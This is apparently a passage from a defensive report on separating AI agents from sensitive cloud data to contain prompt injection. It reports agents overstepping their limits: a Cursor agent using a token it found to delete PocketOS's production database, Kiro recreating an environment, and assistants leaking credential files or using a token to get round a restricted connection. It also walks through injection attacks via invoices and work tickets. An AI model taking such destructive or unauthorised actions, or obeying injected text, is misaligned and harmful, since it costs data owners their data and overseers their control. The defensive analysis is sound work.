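VPC (virtual private cloud, a customer's private network) Service Controls add a further check. An administrator draws a perimeter around one or more projects. Google then blocks requests that cross the perimeter to reach its storage, database and other supported services, even if the caller has permission, unless a rule allows them. If the AI project and the payroll project are in different perimeters, a request from the AI project to the payroll project needs an exit rule from the first perimeter and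 an entry rule into the second, much like the AWS arrangement. If both projects are inside the same perimeter, it doesn't restrict requests between them.

On Azure, the separation between subscriptions depends mainly on whether they share a *directory*, which holds the identities of a company's staff and software in Microsoft's Entra ID service. Each subscription trusts one directory, and a company usually connects all its subscriptions to the same one. An administrator grants access with a *role assignment*, which gives an identity certain permissions on a resource or on something that contains it. As on Google Cloud, the payroll team can assign a role to the AI agent's identity without approval in the AI subscription.

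Each subscription still has its own resources and usage limits, and a role assignment in one has no effect in another. But the subscriptions share the same identities. A role assigned on a *management group*, which contains several subscriptions, applies to all of them. A Global Administrator of the directory can give themselves the right to assign roles in every subscription. A company that wants the payroll system to survive the loss of its main directory needs a second directory, with its own administrators and sign-in arrangements.

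| | AWS accounts | Google Cloud projects | Azure subscriptions in one directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must allow a request from outside | Policies in both accounts | An allow policy covering the resource | A role assignment covering the resource |
| Stronger barriers available | SCPs and RCPs | Deny policies, principal access boundaries, VPC Service Controls | A separate directory |
| Who can undo the separation | Administrators of the management account | Organisation administrators | Global Administrators |

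A company can use this report's design on Google Cloud or Azure, but one wrong permission grant does more damage there. On Google Cloud, the company should put the AI project outside the payroll perimeter, and on Azure it should regularly check which identities have roles over the payroll data.

### Authority over every account

The separation between accounts depends on controlling who can change it, which on AWS mainly means securing the management account. When a company creates a member account through AWS Organizations, the service that manages the group of accounts, AWS automatically adds a role called OrganizationAccountAccessRole. Anyone in the management account who is allowed to assume this role gets full administrative permissions in the new account. An attacker who controls an administrator's session in the management account can therefore get into the orders, payroll and AI accounts.

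SCPs don't restrict identities in the management account, and RCPs don't protect resources in it. An RCP on the payroll account does apply to callers from the management account, but an administrator in the management account can detach it first. AWS therefore advises customers to limit who can access the management account and to run their systems in other accounts. It also lets them delegate some administrative work to member accounts, where SCPs and RCPs still apply. An older company may have trouble following this advice if it created its organisation from its original account, because its early systems may still run there. According to AWS's *The management account, trusted access, and delegated administrators*, an organisation can't change its management account.

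Some consultants think this gives one organisation too much power. Wittig (2020) argued in *AWS Account Structure* that AWS Organizations had weakened the isolation that made separate accounts worth having. He described a company with hundreds of accounts in a single organisation, where one administrator could in theory delete all the company's data, including the backups. He recommended splitting such a company's accounts into several organisations of 10 to 50 each.

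Wittig also advised against SCPs. At another company, a central board used an SCP to permit only the services it had approved. Engineers lost time when requests were denied for reasons they didn't understand, and the administrators were afraid to change the policy because a change could interrupt systems in every account.

Wittig's warning about concentrated power still holds, since AWS still creates the administrator role by default. His advice on SCPs is less suited to this problem, because an SCP that lists every approved service affects all of a company's engineers, while a policy that keeps one AI account out of one payroll account affects almost nobody. He also wrote before RCPs existed. The retailer could adopt the useful half of his proposal by putting its backups, and perhaps payroll, in a second organisation with different administrators, and still use organisation policies in both.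 Roles and bucket policies work between organisations as they do within one, so the agent's permitted requests would still work. The retailer would have to maintain a second set of administrators and policies.

A *deployment pipeline*, the software that installs changes to a company's systems, can have almost as much power as the management account, because many pipelines have rights in every account. AWS's StackSets, for example, can install the same roles and policies in many accounts from one template, which saves work and keeps the accounts consistent. AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* recommends considering StackSets for this.

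Suppose the retailer lets a coding agent edit those templates and deploys its changes automatically. A hijacked agent could give its own role permission to read payroll and add that role to the payroll bucket's policy. After the next deployment, both accounts would allow the request. The RCP above would still block it, provided the pipeline couldn't edit the RCP. The retailer should keep organisation policies out of the pipeline that the agent can influence, and have a person approve any change to access in the data accounts.

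An employee signed in to both accounts as an administrator creates the same link without a pipeline, because an AI agent running on the employee's laptop can use both sessions.

### Networks and provider flaws

AWS's policy checks apply to requests made to AWS's services, not to every connection between two computers. A company can join the private networks of two accounts so that programs in one can connect directly to programs in the other. If the payroll database accepts a username and password over that connection, access depends only on the database's own login check, and AWS doesn't check the agent's role, the SCPs or the RCPs.

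This gives a hijacked agent a way into the payroll account even though it has no cloud permissions there. The agent needs only a password, perhaps from an old configuration file, or an internal web page that requires no password because its developers assumed everyone on the network was an employee. Companies can also connect networks across Google Cloud projects or Azure subscriptions, with the same result. The simplest remedy is not to connect the AI account's network to those of the data accounts. If the agent needs one service in a data account, the company can open a connection to that service alone.

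The provider's own software can also fail. Between 4 December 2025 and 26 January 2026, AWS did not fully enforce SCPs for Bedrock requests that used long-lived keys and a particular web address, according to Aviatrix, a security vendor that cites research by Sonrai. Someone could have used these requests to perform actions that a customer's correctly written SCP prohibited. AWS fixed the fault and confirmed that it had affected no customers.

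The fault concerned requests to Bedrock, so it would not by itself have given access to a payroll bucket. But an administrator who checked every policy during those weeks would have found nothing wrong. A company can partly guard against such a fault by having two different mechanisms refuse the same request, such as an SCP on the AI account and an RCP on the payroll account, but it can do little about a fault in the software that evaluates all the policies.

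A flaw in one of AWS's own AI security tools could send a customer's data out across the account boundary. AWS (2026) announced in September that a plugin for its Security Agent, which reviews code for weaknesses, sent customers' source code to a storage bucket without checking who owned the bucket. The bucket's name could be worked out from the customer's account number, which can be public, so an attacker could register the name first and receive the code, along with any credentials in it. The flaw affects versions before 1.1.0, and customers had to update the plugin themselves.

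The two-sided rule is little help against this kind of leak. The customer's software has permission to write files, and the attacker, who owns the destination bucket, will grant the permission needed on that side. An RCP doesn't help either, because it protects only resources inside the organisation. The customer can still block these writes on the caller's side, with an SCP that stops its identities from writing to buckets outside the organisation.

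## Deciding which account holds the AI system and which holds the data

An account boundary protects data only from software on the other side of it, so a company has to choose what goes on each side. Suppose a wholesaler's finance team uses an AI assistant to read suppliers' invoices and draft payments. Anyone who can send the firm an invoice can put text in front of the model. The assistant needs the firm's 5,000 invoices, but not the 200,400 customer and payroll records the firm also keeps on AWS.

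### AWS's reference layout

AWS calls its model arrangement of accounts and security services the Security Reference Architecture (SRA). AWS (2026) published the current guide to applying it to AI systems in February. Three accounts matter most for prompt injection:

- The *Generative AI account* contains Bedrock and whatever the company builds on it, including agents, the tools they call and the documents they search.
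- The *Application account* contains the company's ordinary business software. For the wholesaler, this is the finance system.
- The *Log Archive account* contains security logs and backups from the other accounts.

AWS's *Integrating a traditional cloud workload with Amazon Bedrock* gives four reasons for keeping the AI and application accounts apart. Each account has a clear purpose and owner, AI systems get less access to sensitive data, the company can apply different security controls to each account, and a failure in one does less harm to the other. Different controls are useful because an AI account can often have stricter ones. For example, the wholesaler could use an SCP to stop everything in the Generative AI account from using database services, but the same rule would break the finance system if it applied to that system's account.

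In AWS's *Security OU* (an organisational unit, or OU, is a group of accounts that can share policies), the Log Archive account has storage that nobody can change and only controlled, automated processes can use. Staff analyse the logs from another account. This also divides responsibility, since the wholesaler's AI team can change its agents but can't edit the record of what they did.

### The software that executes tool calls

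A company can copy this layout and still leave a hijacked agent next to its data if the software that executes the model's tool calls runs outside the AI account. Suppose the wholesaler's finance system runs the agent loop in the Application account and contacts the Generative AI account only to get the model's next response. A malicious invoice makes the model request the payroll table. The finance system executes that request under its own role, so if that role can read payroll, the attacker gets the data even though the model is in another account. To prevent this, the software that executes tool calls has to run in the Generative AI account too, where AWS's layout places agents and their tools.

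Some assistants don't need tools. The finance system could send the text of one invoice to the model and get back a supplier name, an amount and a due date. The Generative AI account would then need no access to the wholesaler's data, and hidden text in the invoice could at worst produce false details. A firm that only wants to stop typing in invoices by hand should prefer this design to an agent.

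The account boundary also doesn't protect data that a company copies into the AI account from a hijacked agent. AWS puts *knowledge bases* there, which are searchable document collections for retrieval-augmented generation. If the wholesaler loads personnel files into one so that staff can ask about their holiday entitlement, a hijacked agent may be able to read them without contacting the payroll account. AWS recommends scanning the source files for sensitive data and removing personal details before indexing them. Leaving such files out is safer, because a scanner can miss sensitive data.

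Until December 2025, AWS published its generative AI advice in the general SRA guide. There, AWS told companies they could merge the Application and Generative AI accounts if their design required the services to be together or they used generative AI throughout the organisation. Merging is less risky when the merged account holds only data that the AI system needs anyway. The wholesaler could run the assistant in the same account as the invoices and keep the customer and payroll records elsewhere. A hijack would expose the same 5,000 invoices, because the assistant can read all of them in either design. But the wholesaler would lose some protection against tampering, because one mistaken permission could let the assistant change or delete invoices that it only needs to read.

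### The invoice assistant in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone gives the assistant's role far too broad a permission, enough to read every record the firm holds. If all the records are in the assistant's own account, that mistake alone exposes 205,400 records instead of 5,000. The expected reach, or the average over many firms in the same position, is:

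0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 205,400 = 25,040 records

Now suppose the customer and payroll records are in a separate account. Both accounts must allow a request between them, so exposing those records also takes a mistake in the data account's policies. If that mistake has a 10% chance too, and the two are independent, both happen 1% of the time:

0.99 × 5,000 + 0.01 × 205,400 = 7,004 records

The assistant needs 5,000 of these records, so separation cuts the expected number it can reach unnecessarily from 20,040 to 2,004. The worst case is still 205,400 records, but it is a tenth as likely.

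This comparison slightly understates the benefit of separate accounts, because in a single account a careless policy on the data can expose it even if the assistant's role is correct. If that mistake also has an independent 10% chance, at least one of the two mistakes happens 19% of the time, and the expected reach in one account rises to 43,076 records.

On the other hand, the two mistakes may well not be independent. An engineer connecting the assistant might get an "access denied" error and loosen the policies on both sides until it goes away. Or a platform team might set up every account from one template that lets each role read all storage and opens each bucket to the whole company. Let *q* be the chance of a mistake on the data side when the assistant's role already has the over-broad permission. With separate accounts, the expected reach is:

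5,000 + 0.1 × *q* × 200,400

| Chance that the second mistake accompanies the first (*q*) | Expected reach, separate accounts |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 7,004 records |
| 50% | 15,020 records |
| 100% (one team or template makes both) | 25,040 records |

At 100%, there is no gain over the original single-account figure. The wholesaler can keep *q* low by having the payroll team rather than the AI team write the payroll account's policies, and by not including access for outside callers in shared templates.

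The invoices also belong in a different account from payroll. Suppose the wholesaler puts both in one data account, and the assistant's software enters by assuming a role there. AWS then treats the software as a local caller, so an over-broad policy on that role exposes payroll. If this mistake has a 10% chance, the expected reach is back to 25,040 records, even though the AI system has its own account.

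### Trust zones inside one account

AWS doesn't always tell customers to use separate accounts for agents. Its Agentic AI Lens lists 150 recommended practices in *Appendix A*, and none of their titles mentions separate accounts. The closest practice is *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*, which sorts agents into public, internal operational and privileged *trust zones*. The wholesaler might put the invoice assistant in the public zone, an agent that matches invoices to orders in the internal zone, and an agent that releases payments in the privileged zone.

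AWS builds the zones from several layers of control:

1. Separate private networks, or firewall rules within one network, limit which zones can connect.
2. A resource-based policy on each agent lists the identities that may call it.
3. Each agent checks who is sending it instructions and accepts them only from an authorised coordinator.
4. Rules on the tools refuse calls from agents in the wrong zone.
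5. Automated checks raise an alarm when someone changes a setting in a way that opens a path between zones.

These controls govern whether one agent may give instructions to another, which separate accounts don't determine. If the payment agent accepts instructions from any agent that can contact it, a hijacked invoice assistant may be able to start a payment without reading any payroll records. AWS rates the risk of omitting the zones as high.

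Zones within one account protect data less well than separate accounts, because one overly broad permission is usually enough to allow access from one zone to another. The wholesaler can use both methods by giving the privileged zone its own account. Network rules and permissions are probably enough to separate two zones that hold equally sensitive data.

### One AI account or several

AWS's reference layout has one Generative AI account for the whole company. This makes it easier for a central team to apply the same filters, logging and usage limits to every AI system. But it also puts every system's prompts, memory and tools in the same account, where one role with overly broad permissions can expose all of them.

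Customers may get such a role by default. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a default role for agents on AgentCore let an agent read or alter the memory of every other agent in the account, provided the attacker knew the memory's identifier. Suppose the wholesaler also runs a personnel assistant whose memory includes employees' complaints about their managers. If both assistants share an account and the invoice assistant has that default role, a malicious invoice could expose the complaints even though the payroll database is in another account. If each assistant has its own account, the default role alone doesn't give the invoice assistant access to the personnel assistant's memory.

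In its earlier edition, AWS thought one account with separate roles could work for companies that mainly use ready-made models. It suggested using more accounts when groups of users carry different risks or when a company customises models with its customers' data.

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *AgentOps* (2026), which republishes an AWS article, describes another AWS layout, in which each line of business has its own development, pre-production and production accounts. The whole company also shares one account that holds packaged software, files and stored credentials, so a company with ten lines of business would have 31 accounts. The shared account needs at least as much protection as the production accounts, because anyone who can replace its software may be able to change agents across the company, and an agent that can read its credentials may get into several other accounts.

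Who can put text into an AI system and what the system holds are better guides to risk than the organisation chart. The wholesaler's invoice assistant reads strangers' text and its personnel assistant holds private information, so they belong in different accounts even if one team runs both. Separating two assistants that read the same suppliers' emails and use the same invoices adds little protection. Every extra account also takes staff time to maintain, so a company that can manage only a few AI accounts should divide its systems by risk before dividing them by team.

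### Separating test from production

AWS has long advised customers to keep development, test and production environments apart, so that an experiment in one doesn't disturb the others. Security testing gives AI developers another reason, because an agent that follows a test injection actually sends the email or deletes the record.

AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* recommends giving test agents their own memory, tools and credentials, and using imitation services where possible. If test and production agents shared memory, an agent could store an attacker's text during a test and act on it later while helping a real user. AWS relies on network rules and permissions for this isolation, but a company can strengthen it by running tests in a separate account. *Appendix A* to AWS's guide on organising accounts also recommends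 separate accounts for deployment tools, to isolate them from both test and production.

Two recent incidents involved AI agents with access to production systems. Both resulted from mistakes by the agents or their operators, not from prompt injection, so they are evidence only of what that access allowed.

The first incident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The company's founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes before release. It tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request to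 Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Within nine seconds, Railway's software had deleted the production database and appeared to have deleted the backups too.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to everything in its Railway account. Crane wrote that he hadn't known this and that Railway offered no narrower tokens. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed the request and the token's breadth, but said customers could create tokens for a single project or environment. He admitted that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. He distinguished those tokens by how much of an account they cover, not by which actions they permit, so Crane may have been right that he couldn't get one for domain changes alone.

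Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway then recovered the lost data, and both companies confirmed the recovery, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Railway also changed its software so that customers can undo such deletions for 48 hours (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. The token and the deletion request, which both companies describe, are enough to explain how a staging task affected production.

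Separate accounts for staging and production might not have protected PocketOS. A token for managing the live service's domains would probably have belonged to the production account, and the agent would have found it on the same machine. PocketOS also needed to keep production credentials away from any agent doing staging work. A backup in an account that the token couldn't access would have helped whether or not staging and production had separate accounts.

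The second incident happened at AWS in December 2025. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises the newspaper's story. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

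Amazon's statement gives no duration and doesn't describe what Kiro did, so it doesn't address the sources' account of the deletion. The dispute is mainly about whether to blame the agent or the people who gave it access. According to Amazon, a mistake in one role disrupted a production service. A separate test account can't prevent that if the agent already has production access. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so a second person can now catch such a mistake.

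## Giving the AI system the fewest permissions it needs

Even with separate accounts, a hijacked agent can use everything its role allows inside the AI account, plus whatever other accounts have granted it. AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it holds, whatever the developer intended. It suggests basing permissions on how much damage the company could accept if the agent went beyond its job. Many companies skip this step because they accept the permissions that the cloud provider's tools set up.

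### Default permissions on AWS and Google Cloud

Unit 42 published two studies of such defaults in spring 2026. "Agent God Mode", from April, examined the starter toolkit for AgentCore, which let a developer use one command to set up an agent's running environment, its memory, a store for its *container image* (the packaged program and its files) and the role it ran under. Unit 42 deployed agents this way and checked the role's policy. Besides the access to every agent's memory described earlier, the role had account-wide permission to download any container image, start any other agent, and run code in any *code interpreter*, a service that executes programs for agents.

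These permissions were more dangerous together. An attacker needed a memory's identifier to read that memory, but Unit 42 found an identifier in an agent's image, which the same role could download. Each code interpreter also runs under its own role, so an agent that can use another agent's interpreter gains that interpreter's permissions.

Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025. AWS replied that nobody should use these roles in a production system and added a warning to its documentation. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* calls the problem a failure of design, not a bug that one patch could fix. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* now recommends a different tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. In December 2026, the sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* did not give an agent access to other agents or their memories, but it still let the agent download every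 image in the account.

In August, AWS (2026) introduced another broad default with role manager, which creates roles automatically when customers set up certain services. It is on by default in accounts created through what AWS calls its new experience. If a customer runs its own code on Lambda, a service for running small programs, AWS can't know in advance which permissions the code will need. According to AWS, role manager therefore attaches a policy called PowerUserAccess, which covers AWS services generally but not the management of roles, organisations or account settings.

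If an agent's tool runs on Lambda with this policy, it could read any bucket in the AI account. Reading a bucket in another account requires permission on both the caller's side and the bucket's side, and this policy would already grant the caller's. AWS advises customers to turn role manager off and narrow its roles before a system goes live. Customers can also block role manager with a service control policy (SCP).

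Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March, looked at Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building AI systems. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool they had written to reveal the agent's credentials. These belonged to a *service agent*, an identity that Google manages so that its service can work in a customer's project. By default, this identity could list and read every storage bucket in the project. It could also download Google's private software images, which ordinary customer identities could not.

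The credentials were also valid for Gmail, Google Drive and other office services, and customers couldn't change that. But the identity had no permissions in those services by default, so the credentials alone didn't give access to anyone's mail.

Google changed its process for deploying agents and revised its documentation, and SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* presents these changes as the fix. Google also recommends that customers replace the default identity with their own service account. Neither SecurityWeek nor Unit 42 reports that Google reduced the default permissions, so customers should check them.

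Both studies start with an agent the attacker already controls, and Palo Alto Networks sells products that look for excessive permissions. The findings about permissions are still solid, because AWS agreed that its roles were too broad and Google's own documentation listed what its service agent could do.

Separate accounts would have contained part of the damage. The AWS toolkit's permissions covered a single account, so they would not by themselves have given access to the wholesaler's payroll account. But if the personnel assistant also ran in the AI account and had legitimate access to payroll, a hijacked invoice assistant could have started it and used it to get payroll records. Giving each assistant its own account would have prevented this. On Google Cloud, payroll files in another project would have been safe unless someone had granted the service agent access to them. Documents in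 the agent's own project would still have been exposed, and the customer could not have protected Google's images however it arranged its projects.

### The invoice assistant's role

The wholesaler can avoid these defaults by writing the invoice assistant's role itself, starting with an identity that nothing else uses. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* warns against lending an agent an employee's role or sharing one identity among several agents. An employee's permissions cover all of that person's work, which for a finance manager may include approving payments. A separate identity also makes the agent's actions easier to identify in the audit logs. AWS suggests tagging every agent's role and using an SCP to stop tagged roles from assuming roles meant for people.

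The role then needs access to the invoices. A developer in a hurry might write this:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

This is enough for the job:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"
}
```

The first version allows every S3 action on every bucket, so a hijacked assistant could delete the invoices as well as read them. The second allows it only to read files in one bucket. The assistant can't list the files, so the finance system has to supply the name of each invoice. If the names are long and random, an attacker can't easily guess them and read all 5,000 invoices. AWS's guide to the toolkit narrows that role in the same way, from all image stores to one and from all models to two.

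The assistant can save its draft payments in the AI account for the finance system to collect, so it does not need permission to write to the invoice account.

The role's credentials should be temporary. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Short sessions help most when a credential leaks and nobody notices. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them* (2026) describes a test in which GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository. An AI agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated. One was an AWS key that the next revision had removed but that was still in the repository's history. A temporary key left there would have stopped working when its session expired.

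Credential expiry does less against a fast attacker. Microsoft disclosed a case in November 2026 in which an attacker's agent searched public code, found a leaked credential and began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a store for passwords and keys. According to Help Net Security, this took five minutes. Expiry also does little against a hijacked agent, because the agent's software gets a new credential when the old one expires. AWS warns that any code running in the virtual machine it provides for an AgentCore agent can obtain the role's credentials.

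A session policy can narrow each credential further. For example, if the assistant's role can read invoices and supplier records but one of its tools needs only invoices, the software can request a session limited to invoices for that tool. This limit works if the model can only choose between tools. If the model can also write and run code, that code could request a session without the restriction, so the role itself has to be narrow enough to be safe.

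The assistant must not be able to widen its own access either. Its role should have no permission to create roles, change policies or *pass* a role to a service, which means starting other software that runs under that role. If the assistant could pass a stronger role, it could use that software to do things its own role doesn't allow. AWS also recommends a permissions boundary on every agent's role, to limit its access even if someone later attaches a broader policy. The agent must not be able to remove the boundary. An SCP can block all these actions throughout the AI account, except for the administrators who maintain it.

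### Three ways to reach data in another account

The invoices are in a different account from the assistant, so the wholesaler also has to choose how the assistant gets to them.

One option is to let the assistant assume a role in the invoice account, as in the retailer's design. One role can cover files, a database and encryption keys, which suits an agent that needs several services. But AWS then treats the assistant as a local caller, so a single mistake in the invoice account may expose more data.

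Another method is to grant access on the resource itself, by naming the assistant's role in the bucket's policy. Only some services accept such policies. According to AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, they include AgentCore's Runtime, Memory and Gateway (a service that passes agents' requests to tools), so a company can also use these policies to control who may call its agents.

The wholesaler could instead give the assistant no access to the bucket. The invoice team would run, in its own account, a small program that takes an invoice number and returns that invoice. The assistant would have permission only to call the program. With direct access to the files, an attacker might need only minutes to copy all 5,000 invoices. If the program answered at most 60 requests an hour, copying them would take more than 83 hours, which would give the company time to notice.

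| Method | What both accounts must allow | Data open to a hijacked assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the data account | The request to assume the role | All 5,000 invoices | One local mistake can expose more |
| Grant on the bucket | Every request for a file | All 5,000 invoices | Only some services support it |
| Fixed-query service | Every call to the service | One invoice per call, up to the hourly limit | Someone has to write and maintain it |

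The service's code has to treat the invoice number as untrusted, since an attacker may have chosen it. It should check the number's format and use a parameterised query if it looks the number up in a database. The service's role should also have only the permissions it needs. This can be difficult with AgentCore Gateway, because a gateway uses one role for all the tools behind it, and that role needs every permission that any of those tools requires.

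For a single bucket of invoices, a grant on the bucket is probably best because it is simple and keeps the two-sided check on each request. The fixed-query service is worth the extra work for customer and payroll records, because an assistant usually needs those one at a time and losing all of them would be far worse than losing one.

### Passing on the user's identity

A fixed-query service must still check whose record it may return. For example, the wholesaler's personnel assistant tells employees how much holiday they have left. If it requests an employee's record under its own role, the payroll service has no way to check whether that employee or a colleague asked. The colleague could then get the employee's information without any prompt injection, which is an example of the confused deputy problem.

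To prevent this, the software can carry the employee's identity along with each request. On AgentCore, it works roughly as follows:

1. The employee signs in, and the company's sign-in service issues a *token*, a digitally signed statement of who the employee is.
2. AgentCore checks the token before the question reaches the agent.
3. AgentCore issues a second token that identifies both the agent and the employee.
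4. The agent's software attaches that identity to its request for data.
5. The payroll service checks it and returns only what this employee may see.

With both checks in place, the agent can read only data that both its own role and the user may read. Suppose the wholesaler has 400 employees, and the personnel assistant may read everyone's holiday balance but no salaries. For an ordinary employee, who may see only their own record, the assistant can read one holiday balance. For the head of personnel, it can read all 400 balances, but still no salaries. If the assistant used the employee's login instead, it could read everything the employee can, including their email and files.

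This addresses the confused deputy problem in much the same way as Example Corp's customer identifiers. The payroll service compares the record requested with the employee named in the token, which injected text can't change because it is signed. The model therefore doesn't need to identify whose instruction it is processing.

Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes how AWS applies the method to a customer database shared by sales and finance. Sales staff may see contracts, and finance staff may see invoices and payment records. The DynamoDB database returns only the records of the user's department, and Salesforce, an outside service, applies its own sharing rules. The searchable document collections are less well protected because the application filters documents by department, rather than AWS's permission system. AWS recommends separate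 collections for companies that need stricter isolation.

The token identifies the signed-in user, not the author of injected text. If the head of personnel asks the assistant to summarise a CV that contains hidden instructions, the attacker can reach everything in *A* ∩ *U*. EchoLeak worked within a limit of this kind. The method also doesn't protect the invoice assistant when it processes suppliers' emails automatically, because no user is signed in.

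AgentCore can issue a token for any user ID that the calling software supplies, without verifying the ID. AWS tells customers with verified tokens to deny permission for this in production, but the sample role on the same page grants it. If a company copies that role, a hijacked agent's code could request a token in another employee's name. AWS also advises giving an agent's role no more privileges than the people or programs that can start the agent have. This limit is a useful fallback for older systems that can't check a user's token.

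### Credentials within the agent's reach

A narrow role doesn't limit what an agent can do with other credentials it finds. If a developer's laptop holds keys for the AI, invoice and payroll accounts, a coding agent running there could use any of them, and its requests would look to AWS like the developer's. AWS notes that developers often run coding agents under their own administrator credentials or even production roles.

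TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two cases involving credentials and employees' AI assistants, which the security company NordLayer reported in November 2026. In the first, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a file containing a GitLab access token. The file also held production passwords, a token for a human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant read all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs can share) and exposed more passwords.

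The second case concerned Confluence, which the company used for internal documentation. An employee's assistant apparently couldn't read certain pages through its official connection, which used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The employee asked whether creating a Confluence access token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The employee suggested this route, although TechRadar describes the agent as having bypassed the company's restrictions. The company had restricted the MCP connection but not access by token, and a limit in Confluence itself would have covered both.

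NordLayer found the cases with its own monitoring product, and TechRadar doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check the details. Neither case involved an attacker, but Zenity Labs has shown that an attacker can exploit the same kind of access. In its demonstration, text in a work ticket made a coding agent try to send a developer's AWS credentials to an outside website. The researcher had turned off automatic execution, which stopped the final step.

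Agents can also leave credentials where other people can find them. When a developer permanently approves a command, Claude Code saves it, including any password it contains. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, another security company, found 2,539 secrets, including an administrator's cloud key, in public copies of the file that stores these commands.

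The wholesaler should keep payroll and production keys off any machine where an agent works, and give coding agents a separate role with narrow permissions. AWS can also mark requests made through the MCP servers it manages, so a policy can, for example, let people delete files but block deletions requested by an agent. But an agent that can run commands on the laptop can contact AWS directly, and those requests don't carry the mark.

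### Why an agent's needs are hard to specify

Applying least privilege requires knowing what the software needs. For an ordinary program, a developer can read the code, list the requests it makes and write a policy to match, but even this is easy to get wrong. AWS's *Deployment roles* reports that the first code review of one sample project missed 36 necessary actions, which were found through logs, and that the team refined the policies over seven deployments. Those policies were for installing the project, which is far more predictable than an agent's work.

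An agent's code shows which tools the model can use, but not which ones it will use or how. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with phone apps, whose developers know what the app is for and can choose its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent often gets its task later, in ordinary and incomplete language. "Deal with the overdue invoices" might mean listing them, writing to suppliers or paying them, and each of these needs different permissions.

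Software could work out new permissions for each task, but if it uses the agent's whole conversation to do so, any attacker's text the agent may have read can influence the decision. Clearing the conversation first is safer, but the agent then loses what it has learned. Christodorescu and colleagues propose formal policy languages, which would let software calculate how each new rule changes the agent's total privileges. They present this as a research problem rather than an available product.

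Many teams find out which permissions an agent needs when it gets an "access denied" error. AWS warns that these teams tend to grant the missing permission without asking whether the request was legitimate, and never remove it. AWS recommends generating policies from records of the permissions the agent has used, then reviewing the policies every quarter. This is better than guessing, but the records can omit a legitimate task that happens once a year, such as year-end accounting. They may also include requests the agent made while hijacked, so a person should check the generated policy before using it.

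The problem is much smaller for an agent with one fixed job. The invoice assistant does the same thing with every invoice, so the wholesaler can write the assistant's policy almost as it would for an ordinary program. A general office assistant needs either broad permissions or constant permission changes. Several narrow agents, each with its own role, are easier to limit. If an unplanned task requires access that one of these agents lacks, the request should fail until a person decides whether to grant it.

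## What still passes between the accounts

An invoice assistant needs invoices to enter the AI account and draft payments to leave it. The cloud provider's permission checks don't detect hidden instructions in a permitted file or verify that a permitted result is correct.

### Business data inside the AI account

To draft payments, the wholesaler's assistant can read one invoice at a time. But finance staff will probably also want to ask it questions such as what the firm spent on packaging last spring, which means searching all 5,000 invoices. The usual way is to build a *search index*, such as an AWS knowledge base, in the AI account. Indexing software splits each invoice into passages and converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The index normally stores each passage's text with its embedding. When someone asks a question, the software converts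 the question into an embedding too and retrieves the passages with the most similar embeddings.

The invoice account's policies don't protect this second copy. AWS applies them only when the indexing software fetches the files, so if the invoice team later withdraws access to the bucket, the copied text stays in the AI account.

The copy also goes out of date. AWS tells customers to run a new sync every time they add, change or remove a file. If the wholesaler syncs at midnight and someone deletes a salary letter saved among the invoices by mistake at 9 a.m., a hijacked assistant can still find the letter for another 15 hours. Closing the project may not remove the data either. When a customer deletes a knowledge base, AWS deletes or keeps the embeddings depending on a setting, but it does not delete the *vector store*, the database that contains them.

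Some indexing software copies permissions too. Google Cloud's *Custom connector* describes connectors that fetch documents, along with the lists of who may read them, for Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses. The search can then apply those lists, but the copied lists go out of date just as the copied documents do. An employee who loses access to a file may still find it through the assistant until the next sync.

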